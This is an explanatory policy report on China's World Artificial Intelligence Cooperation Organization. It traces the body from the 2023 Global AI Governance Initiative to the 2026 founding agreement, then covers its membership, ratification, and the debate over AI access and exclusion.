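# The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization: China's AI Body and the Western-Led Groups

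## Where the proposal came from and what it answered

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The proposal followed almost two years of Chinese diplomacy on AI, during which Beijing repeatedly complained that a few countries and companies control the technology and that developing countries have too little say in how the world governs it. Beijing always gave some attention to the dangers of the most powerful systems, but less than it gave to this complaint.

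### Terms and points of comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is the danger of severe harm from these models, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or systems acting outside human control. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, most of them American or Chinese, so a government can care a great deal about AI and have no frontier developer of its own to regulate.

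Many such governments want capacity-building, meaning help with training, computing power, models and institutions so that their countries can use and govern AI themselves. Most of them belong to the Global South, a loose political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. China counts itself among these countries despite its large AI industry. It promised to remain "a member of the Global South" in the State Council Information Office's white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026).

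WAICO also differs in legal form from some of the bodies people compare it with. An intergovernmental organization is created by treaty and normally has its own staff, budget and voting rules. States negotiate and sign a text, and each then ratifies it to become bound by it. Once enough states have ratified, the organization exists in law. The process can be quick. Thirty-three countries signed the convention on the International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese-initiated body in Hong Kong for settling disputes, on 30 May 2025. According to the State Council Information Office, the convention entered into force on 29 August and the organization began work on 20 October.

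The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. Its seven governments meet under a presidency that rotates each year, and their agreements are political promises. This structure is not necessarily weaker than a treaty organization, because seven like-minded governments can act fast when they want to, and a treaty can create a body that does little more than hold meetings.

A club here means a group of states that chooses its members by shared values or capability instead of admitting any state. The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are both clubs, even though the OECD is based on a treaty. In official Chinese writing the word is an accusation, as in the white paper's claim that "exclusive governing clubs" were losing their foundation.

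Three Western-led bodies matter most for the comparison. The G7 drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019 and collects evidence on national AI policies. The safety-institute network, begun in 2024 and since renamed, links government bodies that test advanced models. The UN has its own AI efforts, chiefly a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue open to every member state.

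### From the 2023 Initiative to the Group of Friends

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China presented it to the United Nations Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

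The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of principles. Its central political claim is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". On that basis, China opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and disruption of the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The second objection names no country, but it seems aimed at the United States, which was by then restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

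The Initiative also addresses safety. The ministry proposed risk-based testing and assessment, cooperation against misuse by terrorists and organized crime, and research practices that keep AI always "under human control". The final paragraph offered Chinese support for talks, within the UN framework, on an international institution to "govern" AI, so China was open to a new AI body from the start.

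China next took a resolution to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Assembly had already adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, a precedent that the American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted in its comment on the Chinese resolution.

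The non-binding UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) contains an agreed list of what capacity-building covers: policy exchanges, technical assistance, workforce training, joint research laboratories, and transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution applies only to civilian AI. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

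Reaching consensus required changes to the language of the 2023 Initiative. The resolution refers repeatedly to human rights, a phrase that does not occur in the Initiative. It drops the Initiative's protest against exclusive groups and coercive measures, and the nearest thing left is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". More than 140 states thus put their names to help for poorer countries without taking China's side against Washington's chip controls.

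China then built support around the resolution. On 25 September 2024 it held a high-level meeting with Zambia at UN headquarters, which the foreign ministry described in *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024) as a way of implementing the text. During the same UN session it announced its own capacity-building plan. On 3 December the two countries launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building ("group of friends" is the UN term for an informal coalition around a topic). Representatives of more than 80 countries attended, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* listed the United States, Britain and France among those attending. Attending a first meeting commits a government to very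 little, but it shows that Western states were not boycotting Chinese work on this subject in late 2024.

China tabled the 2024 resolution with what China Daily called a "core group", and the Group of Friends formed five months later. Some later accounts reverse this order. Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Group of Friends tabled the resolution. The group has continued to meet, and more than 120 representatives attended a session in New York on 5 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends* (2026).

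### The announcement of 26 July 2025

None of this had created an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed one on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a blueprint for vastly expanding American AI exports. Brenda Goh's Reuters report, *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* (2025), described China as positioning itself as an alternative to the United States. The blueprint can hardly have prompted the proposal, because three days is too short to devise an international organization, but it did give Li an easy contrast. Vice President JD Vance had given him another in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris, as Basu summarizes the speech, that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety were a hindrance.

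Li made two arguments. He said that key resources and capabilities were concentrated in a few countries and enterprises, and that monopolies and restrictions would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", in the translation that The National (2025) printed. He also said that governance was fragmented and that countries needed to align their efforts and build a framework of rules with broad consensus, as Cao Desheng of the state-run China Daily reported in *Nation boosts global AI governance* (2025). A new organization would add to that fragmentation unless most of the countries that matter joined it.

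Li did speak of risk, and Cao's report gives the examples of machine hallucination (an AI system producing false statements as if they were facts), deepfakes and "AI proliferation". The first two are everyday faults and abuses of ordinary systems. The third might mean the spread of dangerous capabilities, or just the spread of AI; Cao does not say which. *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025), from Pandaily, a news site on Chinese technology, also reports in a single sentence that Li insisted AI should stay under human control however it develops, which is a concern about frontier AI.

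Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu put the plan to representatives of more than 30 countries at a roundtable during the conference. China was pitching the idea to American allies as well as to its own partners. Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany all attended, according to the Reuters report that InnovationAus carried as *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*.

### The thirteen-point Action Plan

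The conference issued a second document the same day, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). None of its thirteen points mentions WAICO, so the plan is weak evidence of what the organization's mandate would be, though it is a better guide to what China wanted governments to work on.

On a rough sorting, eight of the thirteen points are about building AI and spreading its use. They deal in turn with opportunities, innovation, industry, infrastructure, open source, data, public services and capacity-building. Three of them carry most of what a poorer country would look for:

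- Point 4 concerns physical means: clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, with support for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".
- Point 5 concerns open-source AI, meaning software and models that their makers publish for others to use and adapt. The drafters wanted cross-border communities of developers, shared technical documentation and an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. That adjective leaves each government free to decide what it will hold back.
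- Point 12 is addressed to the leading AI countries. They should set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, work together on infrastructure and develop datasets with developing countries.

One of the thirteen points, point 10, is devoted to safety. It is the longest, at about 150 words. It calls for timely risk assessment, management of AI by category and tier of risk, a system for testing and evaluation, shared information about threats, and emergency response. It also calls for more research into interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does. The rest covers data security, personal information and the tracing of AI services to prevent misuse.

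Other points include smaller safety measures. Under point 9, public bodies that use AI in health care, education or transport should regularly assess its safety. Point 12 includes platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that one country could accept another's test results. These platforms would matter a good deal if anyone built them, because they would require shared methods and some trust between the testers.

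A government worried about frontier risk would want several of these things, especially testing and emergency response. But point 10 doesn't mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop. The preamble lists "controllability" as a goal but doesn't explain it. The points on access are no more concrete. None of the thirteen points commits anyone to a sum of money, an amount of computing power or a date.

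The other four points concern energy use, technical standards, dialogue among companies and researchers, and the UN. The last of these, point 11, named the UN as the "main channel" and backed its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which governments had not yet set up.

### What officials wanted the organization to do first

The best early source on WAICO's own tasks is Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), published the day after Li's speech. Xinhua cited unnamed "sources involved in the matter," but Cao attributed nearly the same words to Ma Zhaoxu.

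The organization would begin as a platform for cooperation on innovation. China hoped to use it to help countries of the Global South build capacity and develop their own AI industries, and so advance the UN's development goals for 2030. The sources list "further goals" after these. Members would align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and would gradually form a global framework with broad consensus, while respecting differences between national policies. If the order was deliberate, the officials put help and trade in technology well ahead of common rules.

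Xinhua's account does not mention risk, testing or the most advanced models. This omission is not conclusive, because the news report was about 300 words long and Pandaily's version of the same announcement includes preventing misuse among the organization's ultimate aims. Still, if the Chinese government had seen WAICO mainly as an answer to frontier risk, it would probably have told Xinhua, its own news agency.

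In 2023 China had supported UN talks on an institution to govern AI. Now it was proposing to found a cooperation organization itself and inviting willing countries to discuss the arrangements with Beijing. Officials presented the new body as a "useful supplement" to the UN, in Pandaily's rendering, so the two positions are formally compatible. Xinhua's sources gave no reason for the move. One plausible reason is speed, since a willing group can sign a treaty in a year and talks among all the UN's members seldom produce one that fast. Another is that the founder of an organization has more influence over its design than one member state among 193. Basu sees the proposal as part of a wider turn in Chinese policy, from exporting infrastructure and the technical standards that come with it towards reshaping rules and institutions.

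### From Gyeongju to the white paper

Xi presented the proposal himself on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and Japan. This was the first time he had put WAICO forward at a multilateral leaders' summit, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

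Xi gave the organization a single sentence in a speech that also covered carbon emissions and ageing populations. In the official text, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), he hoped that it would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. Xinhua's sources had placed these items among the organization's further goals in July, but Xi now presented them as the means by which it would work. He spoke separately of closing the AI divide, as something China would do with APEC's members. Little can be concluded from the order of clauses in a summit speech, but rules and standards were clearly part of the proposal by then. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement that states signed the following July also repeats Xi's formula of AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

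American policy continued to leave room for China. Basu records that the United States began 2026 by withdrawing from several international bodies, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. Yet in May 2026, ten months after Li's speech and before any state had signed, Basu still found the WAICO proposal "light on logistical and administrative details" and judged that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was offering.

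On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office released the white paper, a 45-page statement of China's views on the international order. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) noted that it came out just as the G7 was publishing its own prescriptions. AI takes up two paragraphs in a chapter on public goods, after climate policy. They cover in turn the 2023 Initiative, the UN resolution, the Group of Friends, the Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO. They give the most space to military risk, calling for weapon systems to stay under human control and for countries to avoid an arms race. Elsewhere the white paper calls for reform of the existing global governance system, not wholesale replacement, with the UN at its centre.

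Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters at the launch that China was accelerating preparations for the organization and welcomed all parties to join, as Zhao Jia reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). The public description had barely changed in eleven months. Four weeks before ministers arrived in Shanghai to sign, CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, repeated the July 2025 wording about innovation, the Global South and common prosperity almost line for line, and still called the headquarters there "tentatively planned".

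## What the founding agreement sets up and how far it has got

The founding agreement placed WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai and made it an independent organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Reuters reported in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* that no country had formally announced its membership before the day of the signing. But Vladimir Putin had backed the proposal in talks with Xi in February, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

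"Independent" means WAICO answers to its own members. It is not part of the UN, and Guterres's presence gave it no UN mandate. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed but not ratified an agreement has little obligation to the others beyond not undermining the agreement's purpose. China was the first to ratify, in November 2026, so every founding member was in that position for almost four months.

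### Purposes and functions

According to Xinhua, WAICO should promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and ensure that the technology is "beneficial, safe and fair". SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, describes the agreement more fully in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The purposes it lists are to close the digital and AI divide, foster an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, mitigate risks, and make AI safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The organization must also respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", a phrase that in Chinese diplomacy usually means that no society's values should be the standard for others.

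These descriptions tend to mention access before safety. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists cooperation first, then access to AI technologies and services, then safe and ethical AI. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* follows the same order. But both probably drew on the Russian government's statement, which Interfax reported in nearly the same words, so the three reports count as one piece of evidence.

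Kazakhstan's government had posted its draft decision to sign for public comment until 15 July, one day before the ceremony. The draft described an organization that would develop common approaches to governance, standards and the safe development of AI "exclusively" for civilian purposes, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The 2024 UN resolution is also limited to civilian AI. If the final text kept this limit, WAICO's work excludes military AI.

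The office of Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, named more specific functions, according to Interfax: closer alignment of technical standards, interoperability (making systems from different suppliers work together) and support for open-source development. Chinese officials had ranked standards below help for the Global South a year earlier, but at least one major member was now presenting them as a main function. Digital Policy Alert also files the agreement under "design and testing standards" in *Algeria*, an entry in its database of digital regulation.

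The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists further tasks in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. Members would exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. These are all forms of coordination. Governments can align their standards by choosing the same specification, and neither Russian account suggests that WAICO could force them to do so.

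### The Council, the Secretariat and the missing clauses

The agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. This power could shape the organization more than its statement of purposes does. SESEC mentions no standing committee on training, standards or safety, so much of WAICO's work will depend on which groups the Council creates.

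The Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization, so the United States and the European Union could attend without signing anything. SESEC does not mention companies, universities or civil society groups as possible observers. The Council would need some other way to bring in the companies that build frontier models, perhaps a working group.

Full membership is open to any state. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes participation as free of conditions "tied to political systems or values". On paper, then, WAICO is not selective about its members in the way the G7 and the OECD are, though it is less clear whether a newcomer needs the Council's approval.

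Neither SESEC nor the governments quoted in the press explain how the Council votes, who pays for the organization, how a member can leave, how members amend the agreement, or how many ratifications bring it into force. A treaty that founds an organization normally covers all of these points, and this one may do so even though the public descriptions leave them out.

The voting rule matters most. If the Council decides by consensus, every member has a veto, and the Council will adopt only what Brazil, Iran and China can all accept. Under majority voting, the smaller members could outvote China. Weighting votes by financial contribution would favour China if it pays the largest share. Compulsory dues would give the Secretariat a steady income but would charge poor countries for an organization meant to help them, while voluntary contributions would let the donors pick the projects.

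None of these accounts mentions a duty for members to change national law, report to the Council, open AI models to inspection or adopt a common standard. The agreement seems to give members a place to work together and let them decide how much to do there.

The way Russia joined supports this reading. Russian law requires parliament to ratify any treaty that makes an international organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. The government accepted this agreement by its own decree, which suggests that its lawyers found no such power in the text. This evidence is indirect, and the clause on the Council's powers would outweigh it.

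### Three work priorities

SESEC also lists three priorities for WAICO's work but does not attribute them to the agreement, so they may be China's programme for the organization rather than something the members agreed by treaty.

The first priority is capacity-building. WAICO would offer policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research to help developing countries gain access to AI technologies and services. These activities are close to those listed in the 2024 UN resolution, so any member that had supported the resolution could accept this priority without changing its position. But SESEC's description gives as few figures and dates as the 2025 Action Plan.

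The second priority is to match supply with demand. A health ministry that wants software to read X-rays, for example, could use WAICO to find an institute or company that can provide it. SESEC connects this work with "AI+", the Chinese government's label for using AI across existing industries, and with joint work on open-source software. This matching needs no legal powers and few staff, so it could start early.

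This market would have few suppliers. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. Grigorenko told Interfax that Russia is one of the few countries with their own large language models, and that he hoped membership would help promote Russian products abroad. China's AI industry is far larger than Russia's, so most of the offers would presumably come from Chinese suppliers. That may be what a buyer wants, but it is also the source of much of the criticism of WAICO.

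The third is support for the UN. WAICO would help carry out the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. In the Compact, governments also agreed to create the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. So on paper, WAICO has promised to help the UN's work on AI governance, not replace it. SESEC does not explain what the help would consist of, and an independent organization can interpret such a promise as it likes.

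Risk appears among the purposes of the organization, but none of the three priorities is about it.

### The members

360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* names all 29 states that signed on 16 July. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more signed, Dominica on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July. SESEC's August list of 37 members combines the two groups.

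| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
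| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

The regional groupings follow SESEC, whose list has 13 Asian states, including Russia. Reuters counted 12 at the ceremony because it put Russia in another region.

The total had risen to 38 by 9 November, according to remarks that day by Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, published as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Klerk.ru also counts 38 signatories. Neither source names the new signatory. The figures of 29, 37 and 38 were each correct for their dates.

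Guo called all 38 states founding members, including those that missed the ceremony. SESEC describes the eight latecomers as "acceding", which in treaty law usually means joining without having signed, but CCTV News and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) report that they signed. So the agreement stayed open for signature after 16 July, which would explain why China treats the early and late signatories alike. Tehran Times lists Iran among the signatories of 16 July, but Iran is missing from 360.ru's list, and CCTV News and Fudan University report that its ambassador signed on 31 July.

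SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and population. The population share looks high. On ordinary population figures, the members have about 3.3 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of the members' total.

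None of the 37 named members belongs to the G7, the European Union or the OECD, which includes South Korea and Mexico. India, the world's most populous country, is also absent, as are Singapore, Nigeria and Egypt. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy that signed, which leaves out Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large investors in AI.

Russia and South Africa sent representatives to the July 2025 roundtable and later signed the agreement. Germany, South Korea and Qatar also sent representatives but did not sign. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, is a founding member too. But joining a new organization is a bigger commitment than co-sponsoring a UN resolution, and by November 2026 WAICO had only about a quarter as many members as the 2024 resolution had co-sponsors.

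### Ratification and the date of 26 November

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November 2026. Beijing Daily published the one-sentence decision as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The decision contains no reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes a clause for the state making it.

Three days later Guo presented this as proof of China's commitment and noted that China had been the first to ratify. He also said that the organization was still in preparation, and that China would push for it to begin operating as a real institution, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

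The WAICO agreement has moved more slowly than the treaty for China's mediation organization in Hong Kong, which was in force 91 days after it was signed. China took 113 days just to ratify the WAICO agreement. That is not long by the standards of treaty-making, and many parliaments would take longer.

Russia came next, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November. For Russia, acceptance takes the place of ratification, but the decree alone did not complete it. The decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, because China is the depositary, the state that keeps the original treaty and records who has joined. A state is normally considered bound once the depositary receives its notice, or from a later date set by the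 treaty.

It is uncertain whether the agreement took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru gives that date for both the agreement and Russia's decree No. 1532. The decree takes effect under Russian law and does not affect whether enough states have ratified the agreement for WAICO to exist.

The timing makes it more likely that the Russian decree, rather than the agreement, took effect on 26 November. China had ratified the agreement only twenty days earlier, and Russia's acceptance was reported on 18 November. To enter into force on the 26th, the agreement would have to need very few ratifications and little or no waiting period. A decree taking effect eight days after publication would be unremarkable. Still, Klerk.ru's opening sentence is plainly about the agreement, which it says Russia's foreign ministry had published, and some treaties do need only a handful of ratifications. A notice from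 China as depositary would settle the matter. Without one, 26 November can be relied on only as the date of the Russian decree.

### The November meeting in Beijing

Representatives of the members met in Beijing in November. Tehran Times called this the "first summit" of WAICO, which overstates the level of the meeting, since the two Iranian speakers it quotes were officials from the foreign ministry and the vice-presidency for science. The newspaper does not describe the meeting as a session of the Council. If the agreement was not yet in force, the Council did not yet legally exist, and the delegates were still preparing the organization.

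In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still finalizing its leadership and governance. In November, Guo did not name a head of the Secretariat or mention a budget. It is also unclear how WAICO will divide its work with the World Data Organization, a Beijing body that SESEC describes as WAICO's northern counterpart for data governance.

Iran proposed a specialized department within WAICO for the ethics of AI, the only proposal that Tehran Times reports in any detail. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, of the vice-presidency for science, argued that AI can be used for good or harm, so its development has to keep pace with ethical considerations without either holding back the other. He said some members had received the idea well. The Council could probably create such a department under its power to set up subsidiary bodies, but Tehran Times reports no decision.

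Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, from Iran's foreign ministry, asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries. He also criticized technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase from China's 2023 Initiative that the UN resolution had left out. In a smaller organization without the United States or its main allies, a member could bring the phrase back at the first meeting.

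Ghaebi also said that the United States and Israel had used AI in their war against Iran, and that this had led to the deaths of 168 students at an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. He urged governments to treat military AI as a grave risk and to keep its use within international law. If WAICO's remit is exclusively civilian, as Kazakhstan's government described it, the members would have to amend the agreement to address military AI, or do so in another forum.

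## The case made by China and the states that joined

Iran's request for affordable computing power draws on an argument that WAICO's supporters have made since 2025. They say that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI capability, that the groups that discuss how to govern AI leave out most states, and that countries without the technology suffer for it. They conclude that there should be an organization that follows the UN Charter, lets any state join, and gives its members access to AI and a voice in the rules.

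Readers can accept much of this case without trusting China, because UN officials make nearly the same complaints about concentration and exclusion and have some evidence for them. It is harder to show that those complaints justify a new organization in Shanghai.

### Who holds the technology

Li Qiang warned in 2025 that a few countries and enterprises could keep AI to themselves. Guterres made a similar point to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. According to the UN's text of his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (2026), he said that computing power, data and expertise "remain concentrated" and that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of the private money going into AI. He did not say how much computing power any country has. His only measure of the divide was that a third of humanity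 is still offline, which has more to do with poverty and missing cables than with a monopoly on AI.

China, like the United States, is on the side of the divide where AI capability is concentrated. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China at the same ceremony, saying that more than half of the world's AI researchers come from there and that Chinese innovators produce the largest share of AI patents, according to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from Kazakhstan's presidency.

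WAICO's supporters can answer that China shares what it makes. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". There is also some evidence of demand for Chinese models. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (2026), an explainer that staff at the magazine India's World prepared with AI assistance, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. In the last week of June 2026, use of Chinese models there reached 25 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), 78 per cent more than use of American ones.

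One marketplace is a poor sample of worldwide use, since many companies buy directly from a model's developer. Still, a health ministry can download an open-weight model and adapt it to its own language without asking anyone. It needs chips to run the model and would need far more to train a new one, so open-weight models spread the use of AI much faster than the ability to build it.

### The 118 countries outside

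The usual evidence for exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The report counted which countries were parties to each of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were in none. Nairametrics' *United Nations raises concern over domination of AI governance* (2024) names the seven as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7.

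About 61 per cent of the UN's members (118 of 193) were in none of the seven initiatives. This supports the claim that most states were left out, but the experts chose the sample, as they acknowledged in an article for the South China Morning Post. They also excluded the texts in which poorer countries were most likely to have had a part, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and both of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. A government could therefore be among the 118 and still have co-sponsored China's resolution.

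The figure is also getting old. In 2025 China and India signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, while the United States and Britain did not, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a declaration, including the United States and China, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Only 75 UN members had been in any of the seven sampled initiatives, so some of the other 118 must have signed in New Delhi. But the declaration contained no concrete commitments, so signing it gave a government very little say.

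Chinese commentary sometimes overstates the complaint. Xu Ying, a commentator for CGTN, wrote in *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (2025) that existing efforts were "partial and often exclusionary". Her examples were the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the UN's own advisory body. The advisory body is a strange example, because it is the source of the figure of 118.

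UN officials use the figure to argue for the UN. UN Geneva (2025) repeated it in September 2025, before a meeting on global AI governance at UN headquarters. The UN's Global Dialogue admits every member state, so it solves the membership problem, whatever its other weaknesses. WAICO had 38 founding members in November 2026. Even if all of them came from the 118, 80 of those countries would still be outside WAICO.

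### Why going without is a harm

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called on governments to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". At the same ceremony, Guterres warned against repeating past injustices in new technologies. Neither man spelled out his reasoning, but presumably both meant that the countries that industrialized first set the terms of trade for everyone else, and that a country without AI will face something similar.

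Governments that joined WAICO made a more practical case. Tokayev told a meeting in August 2025 that advanced technologies were key to national independence, according to Xinhua's *Kazakh President Voices Support for China's Global AI Cooperation Initiative* (2025). He wanted Kazakhstan to support China's proposal, but he also told his specialists to study the Trump administration's AI plan and draw practical conclusions from it, according to Tengrinews' *No time to relax*. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said after the signing that the benefit of joining was to ensure that his country "does not fall behind", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia joins WAICO as founding member to boost AI development* (2026).

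Brazil and South Africa had committed to the principle before WAICO existed. Both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, whose leaders met in Brazil in July 2025, three weeks before Li's proposal. Maiva D'Auria reported on Brazil's BRICS website that the leaders declared the right of all countries to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever their stage of economic development. In the summit's main declaration, which South Africa's foreign ministry published, the leaders underlined the importance of their separate statement on AI (BRICS, 2025). The two governments' position is therefore hard to dismiss as courtesy to China. But a government can accept the principle without joining WAICO, as India, also a BRICS member, has done.

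One example of the danger came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic, according to India's World. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on either model would have had no say in the decision. Xi may well have had such measures in mind when he objected in his speech to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others.

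However, the department lifted the restriction once additional safeguards were in place, which suggests that danger was at least part of its reason. If a model can help someone mount a large cyberattack, withholding it for a time protects poor countries as well as rich ones. Xi did not explain how to tell a justified restriction from an overstretched one. Without such a test, the claim that exclusion is harmful cannot settle who should have access to the most capable models. The claim is much stronger for ordinary systems, such as software that reads X-rays or forecasts floods.

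Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, told India's World that dependence on foreign technology, "whether American or Chinese", is a concern because the supplier can cut off access overnight. A downloaded open-weight model offers some protection, since nobody can take the copy back, but a Chinese cloud service can be cut off just as an American one can.

### What Xi offered

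Xi had not attended the conference in person before 2026. He called the founding of WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South" and then announced three things that China would do over the next five years:

- It would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes.
- It would develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the main bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries.
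- It would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a weather-warning system that runs on AI.

These promises are more concrete than anything in the 2025 Action Plan, which contained no sums or dates. In CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, welcomed the training figure as "a real number, one that will have to be met".

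Five thousand places over five years is only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, though. Even if China reserved every one for the 37 other founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to the ministry that regulates AI in Lesotho, but almost none to Indonesia's supply of engineers. The effect also depends heavily on the length of the training, and Xi did not say whether a place means a week of seminars or a year of study.

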